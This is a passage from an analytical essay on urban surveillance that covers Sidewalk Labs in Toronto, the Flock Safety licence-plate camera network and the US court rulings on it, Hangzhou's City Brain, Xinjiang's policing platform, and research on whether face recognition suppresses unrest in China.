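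Sidewalk's defence rested largely on de-identification, the removal of details that link a record to a person. Collectors would de-identify urban data by default, and the results would normally be open to all, so that Sidewalk could not hoard them. The company also stressed that the trust would add to existing privacy law. This was a fair point about private companies, because a landlord or shopkeeper who installs a camera in Canada has to follow privacy law but does not usually need an independent board's permission first.

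The project's first serious setback came when Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario hired by Sidewalk as an adviser, resigned within days of the proposal. She had understood that every sensor would de-identify data at the source, before anyone could store it, and said that Sidewalk had gone back on this. The timing matters because a collector that removes identifying details later holds an identifiable record until then.

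A stricter technical rule could have met Cavoukian's objection, but other critics objected to the trust itself. Goodman and Powles pointed out that the trust put no limits on what companies could collect and guaranteed no place free of sensors. A company that certified its own data as de-identified would have faced no substantive review. "Urban data" was a category unknown to Canadian law, and it covered people's homes. Anna Artyushina, a researcher on data governance, argued in 2020 that the trust would have turned residents' data into an asset that could earn companies income, under a civic name. On this view, the proposal set out who could share in the data without addressing whether anyone should collect it.

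The critics were right about that order of questions. A trust can be a sensible way to manage data that people have agreed to collect, but the company that wanted to install the sensors proposed this one. In the October 2019 terms, Sidewalk gave up both the trust and the term "urban data".

### Why the project ended

Doctoroff blamed the withdrawal on "unprecedented economic uncertainty" early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which he said had made it too hard to build a viable project on 12 acres. Malone (2021), reviewing *Smart Cities in Canada*, a collection of essays by critics of the project, complains that the book leaves out the project's supporters and that accounts of the withdrawal give the economy too little weight. In the second quarter of 2020, Alphabet's revenue fell for the first time in the company's history.

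Many opponents thought Sidewalk was using the pandemic as an excuse to leave. By then a residents' campaign called #BlockSidewalk had formed, and several advisers and a board member had resigned. But Waterfront Toronto's board had voted to continue after all of this, and it was Sidewalk that left. The formal notice doesn't establish why, because it relied on a clause that applied when either party had refused to approve the plan, and Sidewalk could refuse its own plan for any reason.

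The two explanations work better together. Doctoroff had written in February 2019 that much of the plan was viable only if it included parts of the wider waterfront. Opposition helped push the project back to Quayside, so when the pandemic began, Sidewalk's project was too small, by the company's own estimate, to pay for its infrastructure. Residents changed the project's terms but did not stop it by themselves. Toronto is therefore a partial exception to the claim that residents have no say, one of the five claims tested in Rio.

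Waterfront Toronto's lack of authority is a third candidate. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court, asking in its *Notice of Application* for a declaration that both agreements were beyond Waterfront Toronto's legal powers. Kristina Verner, a Waterfront Toronto executive, replied in *Affidavit of Kristina Verner* that the plan was still changing, either side could walk away and nobody had agreed to build anything. Sidewalk withdrew before a court ruled, so the legal question remained open.

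The corporation's limited powers mattered in a more practical way, because Sidewalk had spent two years negotiating with a partner that could not deliver much of what the company wanted. Waterfront Toronto acknowledged in the October letter that it could not grant the regulatory changes that many of Sidewalk's proposals needed. It also didn't own the land the project might expand onto, and it had no say over funding for the light-rail line. In March 2019 Doctoroff had said that without light rail the project was "not interesting to us".

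Botero Arcila's *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* gives the fullest legal account. It argues that the project may have been bound to fail because no suitable legal framework existed for it. One gap was in privacy law, where Canada has one set of rules for companies' commercial activities and others for public bodies. The rules for a sensor on a lamp post could therefore depend on whether Sidewalk was acting for itself or for the government. Botero Arcila also argues that these laws focus on individuals, which suits a customer signing a contract better than a crowd crossing a square.

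Botero Arcila considers the gap in local government law more important. Governments had designed Waterfront Toronto for conventional infrastructure such as roads and drains, and it lacked the expertise to supervise a digital district. Its arm's-length position from the elected bodies that owned it also seems to have let city officials avoid full political responsibility for the deal. The city prepared late. City of Toronto's *Quayside Update* (2019), a staff report from three weeks before the master plan appeared, shows that the city was still working on the digital infrastructure rules it would use to judge the plan.

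This account explains well why so few people trusted the deal. It explains less convincingly why the project ended, since many cities install sensors under equally poor laws and nothing stops them. Botero Arcila proposes reforming privacy law for public spaces and requiring any body that adopts such technology to be transparent and fit for the task. Flynn and Valverde go further, arguing that a special-purpose agency should not create a smart city because the job belongs to elected bodies such as city councils. Elected control would have made it clear whom Torontonians could vote out, but it would not necessarily have meant less surveillance, since an elected mayor is expanding Rio's camera network.

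## The United States: a licence-plate camera network shared by thousands of agencies

Sidewalk Labs asked Toronto for a whole district at once, and the size of the request helped to defeat it. Flock Safety has reached far more streets through small contracts with American towns, many for fewer than 20 cameras. TechSpot (2026) reports that more than 5,000 communities use the company's products. Police in one place can search pictures taken in another, so a council that votes on a dozen cameras for its own roads is also deciding whether to add them to a national network.

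### From one plate to a national search

Flock's usual licence-plate reader is a camera with a solar panel, mounted on a pole, a traffic light or a patrol car. Other companies' readers do much the same job, but in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr attributes Flock's prominence partly to sharper pictures and a lower price.

The camera photographs each passing car and sends the whole picture to a cloud database. Software there records the plate and other distinctive features of the vehicle, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough*, which covers a 2024 ruling in *United States v. Martin*. Officers can therefore search by a car's description without knowing its plate number. The system sends alerts for cars on watchlists, but it also stores records of cars on no list for later searches.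 Flock's long-standing default is to keep these records for 30 days.

A search in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, in May 2026 shows how little an officer needs to search the camera network. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* that a sheriff's deputy looked up a car because it had a California plate. The search returned about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as grounds for the search, though according to the libertarian magazine Reason he had not yet seen a violation.

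The deputy could not have obtained that history from the county's own cameras. Suppose 1,000 agencies rent 15 cameras each. If they all share, each can search 15,000 cameras instead of 15, and when another agency joins, the other 1,000 can each search 15 more without renting any. A new competitor's cameras may read plates just as well, but a town that switches to them loses access to nearly everything it could search before. This is a kind of vendor lock-in that doesn't depend on contract terms. Sharing also makes drivers in each member town visible to officers in all the others.

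### Who searched whose cameras

Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* states that agencies exclusively own their data and set local policy. Mountain View, California, found in early 2026 that its policy had not prevented unauthorised searches. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board reports that a statewide search setting had been on, without the city's knowledge, for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras since their installation. In just over a year, more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorised. A separate nationwide setting had given access to federal agencies, including the Air Force and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, in breach of state law. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later.

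Most of those 600,000 searches probably had nothing to do with Mountain View, because an officer who searches the whole state reaches every open camera in it. The number is therefore less sinister than it looks, but a driver in Mountain View still turned up in the results whenever a distant officer's query matched their car.

The Berkeley board blames Flock's business model. The company's product is worth more when agencies share, and the board says Flock has repeatedly turned on sharing settings without telling its customers. The board traces these changes to Flock's contractual right to update its platform as it sees fit. A more charitable reading is that Flock chose careless defaults. Mountain View also bears some responsibility, since nobody there was checking the access logs. Under either reading, the board's proposed remedies make sense. It wants Flock to get Berkeley's written agreement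 before changing any sharing feature, and it wants somebody to audit the logs at least monthly.

Immigration enforcement turned these settings into a national issue. In August 2025 an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data through its national search. A month earlier, Berkeley's police had found that outside agencies were using the statewide tool to query the city's data with the search terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the two main federal immigration agencies. A city that refuses federal agencies an account still has little defence against a local officer elsewhere who runs the search for them. California's attorney general has sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with federal agencies, which state law forbids.

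In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. His explanation may be true, but the cameras' local owners in Washington and Illinois had no part in judging it, and critics of state reach object to that.

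Some officers have used the network for private ends. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) notes numerous reported cases of police using plate readers to stalk women. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (The Record, 2026) reports that, according to the Texas governor's office, an officer in Lufkin faced 100 felony charges for misusing Flock information. It also mentions abuse by eight officers in DeKalb County, Georgia. The stalking cases show a clearer pattern by sex than by race or income, the inequalities that critics of smart cities usually describe.

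Audits can catch this behaviour, though they take work. According to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026), an inquiry at the University of Georgia's police department found 85 unauthorised searches by an IT employee, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches, flagged 85 for a closer look, and linked some of those to legitimate work such as homicide investigations. One person can manage a review of that size, but Mountain View's 600,000 searches were too many to check by hand. A town can also discipline only its own officers. Hutto, Texas, said it left the network in September 2026 because its partner agencies were not bound by its rules.

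### Whether a search needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If looking up a car's history counts as a "search" under the Amendment, police will usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. Otherwise, the Amendment doesn't apply. Over the past year, American judges have disagreed about whether these lookups are searches.

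Their disagreement comes from two lines of Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where police had followed a car with the help of a radio beeper, the Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in moving from one place to another. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that people do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, so police need a warrant for an extended history of a phone's location. The Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) to location data that Google held about phones near a crime scene.

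Until October, challenges to plate readers had almost always failed. In *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the federal judge Mark Davis found a network of 176 Flock cameras in Virginia too limited to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. He noted in the opinion, *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), that courts had "almost uniformly" declined to treat database queries as searches. In March, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that police use of a plate reader was not a search. A district court said the same in September, after *Chatrie*, according to the headline of Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). The main exception was a Virginia state court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Bell*, whose reasoning the state's court of appeals later rejected.

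On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill broke the pattern in the Tulsa County case, *United States v. Kyle*. The deputy had stopped the Californian car, questioned the driver, Melisa Kyle, about the places where cameras had recorded it, and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She reasoned that driving in public did not settle the matter, because phones also move about in public and the Supreme Court protects their records. She acknowledged that cameras reveal less than phones do, but found it decisive that the system records every passing car, whether or not anyone suspects the driver, and lets police look back over weeks for any purpose.

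The next day a California judge dismissed a suit challenging San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. Nishar and Crocker (2026) object in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the city's nearly 500 cameras make the system inescapable. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents the plaintiffs and plans to appeal.

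In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning outright in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis wrote that a plate reader gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time", and only if the driver passes a camera. Hill had warned that more cameras could make the system like a fleet of drones that never lost sight of a car. Lewis replied that a court must rule on current facts and not speculate about what Flock may be able to do later.

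Both judges describe the database accurately, but Lewis considers what one photograph reveals, which is very little, while Hill considers what police can do with all of them together. In *Kyle*, they could follow a stranger through several states. Hill's approach seems closer to *Carpenter*, since a single cell-tower record also reveals little. But Lewis has a point about density. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, far fewer than a phone records, and a driver in a county with three cameras has lost much less privacy than one in San Jose.

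Under a rule between these positions, courts would have to decide which queries count as searches. In *Martin*, three sightings did not amount to a search, so perhaps three are acceptable and fifty are not. But an officer can't know how many sightings a query will return until he has run it. Kerr argues that the compromises are all awkward. If the answer depended on the number of cameras, police would stay just below the limit. If it depended on combining records, judges would have to say when ordinary detective work, which has always consisted of connecting facts, becomes a search. Kerr therefore expects courts to split sharply, with some treating plate-reader queries as always a search and others as never one.

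A limit on how long data is kept would at least be easy to follow. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has said that the company will cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. If the shorter period had applied in Tulsa County and the sightings had been evenly spread, the deputy would have seen about a dozen of them. But this is only a default, which the company could reverse more easily than a court could overturn a precedent.

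Even a complete victory for Hill's view would have a limited effect. The remedy in *Kyle* was to keep evidence out of a trial, which doesn't help a woman whose former partner looks her up but never charges her with anything. *Kyle* binds no other court, and the Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling and says it goes against "the overwhelming weight of authority", which was a fair description of the case law at the time of the ruling.

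### Los Angeles: wrong alerts and disputed data

Los Angeles objected to the alerts as well as the searches. The city's inspector general reported in 2026 that in two months the police had investigated 161 car owners, more than two a day, after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The system's accuracy can't be judged from this count without the total number of alerts, but the drivers were wrongly investigated either way. A stop for a stolen car can be frightening. In Cumberland, Rhode Island, the town council ended its contract after a lawsuit over a false arrest connected with its plate readers.

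In July the Los Angeles Police Department announced that it would not renew its contract with Flock, saying it objected to terms that gave the company ownership of data collected in the city. Flock's standard terms leave ownership with the customer but give the company a perpetual right to anonymised data. The department's chief information officer said the dispute was over what would happen to the data after collection. In September the two sides were still negotiating.

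Los Angeles could hold out because it is a very large customer with its own technology staff, while a town that rents 12 cameras will generally accept the contract it is offered. The Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners has also decided that any new plate-reader contract will need public input and a vote.

### How a council comes to buy

EFF (2025) describes how vendors avoid a council's refusal. They offer police a free trial, which needs no formal purchase. By the time the bill arrives, officers rely on the cameras, and the council must vote on whether to take them away. Vendors also use cooperative purchasing, in which a city avoids competitive bidding by buying under a contract that another body negotiated. In other cases, the purchase goes on a consent agenda, a list of routine items that councillors approve in one vote without discussion. EFF campaigns against the cameras, but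 none of these practices is secret or, in itself, improper, and councils use the same shortcuts to buy lorries and printer paper.

The shortcuts do more damage with surveillance because the buyer knows so much less than the seller. In March 2026 a resident of Williamsburg, Virginia, asked the police chief at the College of William & Mary how the college shared its Flock data. The chief wanted to be accurate, so he asked Flock. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports from public records that a Flock vice-president sent him a list of likely questions with scripted answers, suggested that he forward the email as it was, and remarked that "simple, ready-to-share language" often matters as much as the underlying controls. The reply did not directly answer the resident's question. A college spokesman defended the exchange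 as normal reliance on the company's experts, and it is hard to see whom else the chief could have asked. But his main source of information about Flock's conduct was Flock itself, when that conduct was what residents were questioning.

Berkeley's surveillance ordinance requires public notice, a use policy and a council vote before police acquire surveillance technology. Even so, the oversight board received the main Flock contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where it had to discuss it. The board still found terms that were missing from the police department's reports. Flock could transfer the contract, and with it years of plate scans, to any company that bought Flock. It could also leave if a scandal in Berkeley threatened its reputation, but the city had no matching right if Flock had a scandal.

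Funding was even further from public view in Texas. In August 2026 the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a large network of Flock cameras. The claim that officials treat political questions as engineering ones needs a small amendment, because in most of these places officials approved the cameras as purchases and nobody made an engineering argument.

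### What the cameras do for crime

Flock defends its cameras by saying they solve crimes. Its founders wrote to staff in December that "every day we hear a thank you from a victim of a crime" (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). There is no reason to doubt that they receive such messages, but success stories don't show how many of the same cases police would have solved anyway, or how many searches led nowhere.

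Independent evidence that the cameras work is thin for a product used in thousands of towns. Tokson notes that defenders cite studies suggesting that plate readers can reduce car theft. But EFF reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for proof that they worked, received none, and dropped the cameras. Some police and sheriffs who had used the system decided it wasn't worth the money, including the sheriff's office in Madison County, Georgia, and the police chief in Adrian, Michigan, who thought the city could spend the funds better elsewhere. Still, many chiefs gave up the cameras with evident regret, and Los Angeles kept negotiating for a system whose errors its own inspector general had just exposed. Many police plainly find the cameras useful, but that doesn't show how much crime they prevent.

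Because many cities switched their cameras off in 2026, researchers have an unusual chance to test the cameras' effect on car theft. They could compare thefts in those cities with thefts in similar places that kept their cameras. This would be better evidence than testimonials, but not a clean experiment, because places that cancel differ politically from places that don't. A town without cameras may also benefit when a neighbour's camera detects a stolen car, or have more thefts if thieves learn to prefer it.

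Supporters and critics also tend to argue about the cameras as a single thing, although the crime benefit and the privacy harm come partly from different functions. Police can receive an alert for a stolen car without keeping a month of records on everyone else's car or giving access to officers in other states. Detectives who want to know which cars were near a burglary do need stored records, but probably only local ones from the past few days. The case for a searchable national archive has to rest on offenders who travel, not on evidence about local car theft.

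### The cancellations of 2026

EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, four times July's number. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their plate readers, lists plate-reader contracts with any vendor that have been cancelled since the start of 2025, and had counted 284 by 22 October. Both groups want the cameras gone, but the institute links each entry to a source and leaves out places that only paused or changed supplier.

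The reasons on that list vary widely. A commissioner in Frankfort, Kentucky, did not trust another company's "parameters" for the community. Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut". Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract after Flock's representatives missed a meeting. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, said the department could not convince the public to trust the system. In November the council of Columbia, Missouri, voted five to two against renewal after dozens of residents spoke (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). A week later, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its contract (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026).

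The movement crosses party lines. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras on 28 August. Three days later, Florida's transport department banned all plate readers from state highways, shortly after the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that a trip to a roadside store was "none of the government's damn business". The Texas order limits funding and the Florida ban limits location, but neither restricts whom police departments that still have cameras may search for or share data with. Still, in Texas, Plano disabled its cameras after Abbott's order and Hewitt gave up its contract when it lost state funding. Panama City, Florida, ended its contract because its cameras stood on state land.

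Flock responds that it is still growing. A spokeswoman said that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, but did not give the number of new customers. Secure Justice had recorded 165 cancellations by late August, so if Flock counts losses the same way, that ratio would mean roughly 1,650 new cities by then. But Flock may be counting only expired contracts, which could exclude most departures. Of the 30 departures that the Institute for Justice dated to October, 21 were early terminations and only seven were contracts that a place let expire.

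Growth appears to have at least slowed. On 2 December Flock announced that it would cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than it had expected. It had already reduced its workforce through voluntary departures in October. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April. Flock also promised to release a product within weeks to protect its plate readers from misuse, but did not explain how it would work. The layoffs add weight to the Berkeley board's worry about who would get the data if Flock were sold.

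### Getting the cameras down

Residents of these towns have had more say than early critics of smart cities would have predicted, but local decisions have sometimes been hard to enforce. In October Reason reported that Elgin Community College in Illinois had tried to cancel its contract and that Flock had refused. The college tied rubbish bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians cut the bags off. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to turn off, and the department learned of this from a member of the public. In Denver, the mayor extended the contract after the council had unanimously rejected an extension.

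Several councils have ended their camera contracts by refusing to fund the next year's rent. Manvel, Texas, did this and gave 30 days' notice, and councils in Colorado and Wisconsin have also withdrawn funding. This works only where elected members control the budget line, which is a good argument for keeping surveillance spending off consent agendas and not funding it from insurance taxes.

Other customers have kept the technology but switched companies. Stanford University replaced Flock, which had 19 cameras on its campus, with a narrower service from Genetec. Switching addresses the complaint that Flock in particular can't be trusted, and a smaller service may share less, but it doesn't address the complaint that police should not have a record of where everybody drives. Some councils have rejected replacements too. In September Albany, California, let its Flock contract lapse and also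 turned down one with Motorola for fewer cameras, amid worries about immigration enforcement, as Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out*. Englewood, Colorado, also cancelled Flock and refused cameras from Axon.

Each departure also makes the network a little less useful to the agencies that stay. In October the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its contract, which runs until July 2027, partly because the tool had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Nearby Henrico County had ended its contract early the same month.

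## China: city platforms built for the state, and their sale abroad

Residents of Chinese cities cannot vote to stop paying for a surveillance platform, as American towns could when they turned against their plate readers. The companies that supply Chinese cities also need the state's goodwill far more than Flock does. Chinese city platforms range from a traffic system in Hangzhou that began by timing traffic lights to a policing system in the western region of Xinjiang that picks out people for officials to question and sometimes detain.

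### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou, near Shanghai, is home to the e-commerce company Alibaba. In April 2016 the city government asked the company for help with its traffic, and in October the two launched a platform called City Brain. Caprotti and Liu studied the platform by interviewing 11 technology executives, five city officials and two taxi drivers in 2018 (*Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, 2020).

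The first version of City Brain collected data from traffic cameras and from sensors on traffic lights. Software in Alibaba's cloud processed the data in real time, adjusted the lights' timing and could turn a run of lights green for an ambulance. Version 2.0, in 2018, covered 420 square kilometres in three districts and used 3,500 cameras and 1,300 traffic lights, about a quarter of the crossroads. It recognised 12 kinds of incident, including jaywalking and hit-and-runs, and identified offenders by their number plates and increasingly by their appearance. Alerts went straight to the phones of 200 traffic police officers. City Brain chose which officers to send without a dispatcher, whereas in Rio's control room people from different agencies discussed how to respond to an incident.

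Alibaba declared the platform a success in 2017, reporting that average speeds had risen 15.3 per cent and peak-hour congestion had fallen 9.2 per cent. A report to a US congressional commission later credited City Brain with moving Hangzhou from the fifth most congested city in China to the 57th. The improvement may be real, but Alibaba was measuring its own product, and a city's congestion ranking can also improve because it opens metro lines or because traffic gets worse elsewhere.

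The company also claimed 95 per cent accuracy for the 2,500 or more incidents that the system reported each day. If that means that 95 per cent of the reports were correct, about 125 a day were wrong. Hangzhou expects taxi drivers to be polite, and one of the drivers said that if a camera catches somebody walking around the car at a certain point, the system may wrongly record rudeness, which means three points off the licence and a fine of 100 yuan. One driver's complaint can't establish an error rate, but Alibaba's published measures concern speed and efficiency, so they would not have revealed the problem.

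By January 2019 the platform had spread beyond traffic to healthcare, tourism, environmental protection and police services, according to the city's own *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019). Alibaba announced version 3.0 in June 2020, and *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020) lists medical treatment and insurance for the elderly among its intended uses. Envisioning's *Hangzhou City Brain 3.0*, a brief catalogue entry, describes an April 2025 upgrade that added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and reports that the platform is used in more than 20 cities. This growth is function creep only in a loose sense, because the city had announced that it planned to expand the platform. Residents did not approve the expansion, but they had not approved the original purpose either.

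The interviews suggest that government, rather than Alibaba, set the agenda, contrary to what critics of the smart city would expect. Seven employees of Hangzhou's transport department worked on the design. One official said their leader had told them that the software "should feed our demands" and should not dictate the design. The city founded a Bureau of Data Resource in 2017 to standardise its use of data. Hikvision, which supplies cameras for the platform, is more than 40 per cent owned by state enterprises. The central state could also overrule the city. For example, Hangzhou wanted to introduce digital identity cards, but Guangzhou got the permit.

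Caprotti and Liu call this arrangement co-production, meaning that officials and companies shape the platform together. They add that in Western planning the term usually implies a role for citizens, which is very limited here. Alibaba still has power, since the city could not have built the system alone, and the company can sell what it learned to other cities. More than 70 mayors had visited the transport department, according to one of its employees. But even if city hall fully controlled Alibaba, Hangzhou's residents would gain little, because they have hardly any control over city hall.

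### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016 the government has subjected them to mass detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement, under what it calls a campaign against violent terrorism. Police and other officials there use a phone app to connect to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central database that collects records about people and flags some of them for investigation.

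Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, reconstructs the platform from that app. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They worked from the source code and the screens they could recreate, which showed the instructions officers received through the app but not how the central system reached its decisions.

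Human Rights Watch had learned from earlier procurement documents that the platform receives data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, from devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and from checkpoints. Officials add more by hand during home visits, including a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice. The platform links the records to the person's national identity number and sends officers tasks labelled "investigative missions" in the app.

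| What starts an inquiry | Source of the record | What the officer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fuels a car registered to another person | Petrol stations, which read the plate and require the driver to swipe an ID card | Why the driver and owner differ |
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Meter readings | Whether renovation, farming or new appliances explain it |
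| A person moves away from the place where they are registered to live | Locations of phones, ID cards and vehicles | Why they left and whom they are with |
| An ID card disappears from the system | Loss of the card's location trail | The reason, from a menu that includes "subjected to political education" |

The officer then reports whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. Other grounds for suspicion include staying abroad "for too long", using any of 51 internet tools such as WhatsApp, and being related to somebody who has a new phone number. The platform also "matches" people at checkpoints by face, ID card or phone, and some of the checkpoint machines collect phone identifiers without telling the owner. The code lists three responses to a match: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest the person immediately.

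Human Rights Watch had already interviewed people who had left Xinjiang, and their accounts closely match what the app does. A man it calls Ehmet had been released from a political education camp but could not leave his home area, because his ID card set off alarms at checkpoints. Another former detainee, Alim, set off an alarm on entering a shopping mall, and the police advised Alim to stay out of public places. Police also found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who had travelled in from abroad, where the phone was sold with WhatsApp already installed. They sent him to a camp even after his family produced the receipt for the phone.

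These accounts show that people lost their freedom for things the platform treats as suspicious. Human Rights Watch considers estimates of up to a million detainees credible, but the accounts don't show how many of them software brought to the police's attention. Some would have been reported by a neighbour or picked out by one of the 200,000 officials sent to visit and watch families.

The government defends its systems by pointing to real violence in Xinjiang, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and says they find terrorists with precision. The app does direct officers to look for violent videos and for the families of bombers. But most of its categories have no clear connection with violence, and many cover behaviour that was legal under Chinese law, such as having a foreign messaging app or travelling for a long time.

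Most of the rules also don't mention ethnicity or religion, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. But the campaign that uses the results targets Turkic Muslims, so rules that look neutral contribute to very unequal punishment. Better software would not help the people it flags. Even if a petrol station's system never misread a plate, it would still report a woman who had borrowed her brother's car, and the police could still detain her without a lawyer or a trial. Of all the cases so far, this one supports the structural critique most strongly.

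### How capable the systems are

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". This is cruder than the all-seeing systems that Chinese officials and foreign critics both have reasons to describe. Researchers also found code from the Chinese company Face++ for logging in to the app by face, but it did not work, and the company said it had no connection with the platform.

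The Xinjiang platform may not share data with police systems elsewhere in China. When a person disappears from its records, one explanation an officer can choose is that the person has left Xinjiang. A national system would presumably have recorded the move already. Following up the platform's alerts also exhausted officials, one of whom said that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened". The app scored those officials on their performance, so it monitored them too.

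City platforms are similarly patchy. By 2020, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ping An were all testing smart-city products in Chinese cities, several of them in the same city, and Hangzhou and Guangzhou were competing to become the national model. Alibaba said City Brain could process more than 16 hours of video a minute. If that was its full capacity, it could keep up with about 960 live cameras, a little over a quarter of those connected to it.

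All this evidence is at least six years old, and software that interprets video has improved enormously since, so the platforms may no longer be crude. Xinjiang's platform didn't need to be sophisticated, because a simple rule is enough to send an officer to somebody's door if the state has enough officers.

China had no general law on personal data in 2019 but adopted one in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security then issued rules on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. A business may not make face recognition the only way to verify customers when another method would do, and it may not put the equipment in private spaces such as hotel rooms. The rules exempt research and the training of algorithms, and they allow face recognition in public places where public security requires it, provided there are clear signs. They protect people from intrusive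 landlords and shops but do little to restrain the police, whose own ministry helped write them. Even before these rules, Chinese law required a warrant to search a suspect's belongings, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that officials in Xinjiang showed one before going through people's phones.

### Whether face recognition reduces unrest

It is hard to test whether this kind of surveillance keeps a government in power, because the places that buy the most equipment are often those where the government expects trouble. The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found a way to examine the question statistically in *AI-tocracy*, their name for a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocratic government, whose purchases then pay for better AI.

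The study combined three sets of records. An international database built from news reports provided 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, political demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. Government purchasing records covered almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of them public-security contracts with face-recognition companies. A software register showed what those companies later produced.

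Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. In the year after they bought face recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits were desk staff.

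A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the economists also used the weather. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder affects whether a prefecture has protests too, but it is not an obvious reason for police to buy face recognition. When the economists used only the unrest that the weather predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather alone, without protests elsewhere, did not predict purchases, which is evidence against the possibility that storms lead cities to buy monitoring equipment directly, as floods did in Rio.

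The weather also helped them to estimate what the technology did. If face recognition suppresses unrest, conditions that favour protest should produce fewer protests where police already have a lot of it. In simplified form, with every quantity in standard deviations, their estimate was:

unrest = 0.92 × favourable weather − 0.23 × (favourable weather × stock of police face recognition)

Favourable weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in one whose stock was a standard deviation larger. Stocks of cameras and face recognition together reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no measurable difference. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which is some evidence that the reduction came from police use rather than from a generally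 modern local government.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent range from almost nothing to about half. It also describes how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. At average weather, places with large combined stocks of cameras and face recognition had more unrest than others, probably because unrest had led them to buy the equipment.

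The weather is effectively random, but prefectures that invested heavily in equipment may also have had better informers or stricter officials. The economists tested several such explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion. None accounted for the result, though others remain possible. The economists also had data on contracts but not on how police used the equipment, so they can't tell whether any effect came from arrests or from fear of arrest. Nor does a fall in protests show that people had fewer grievances.

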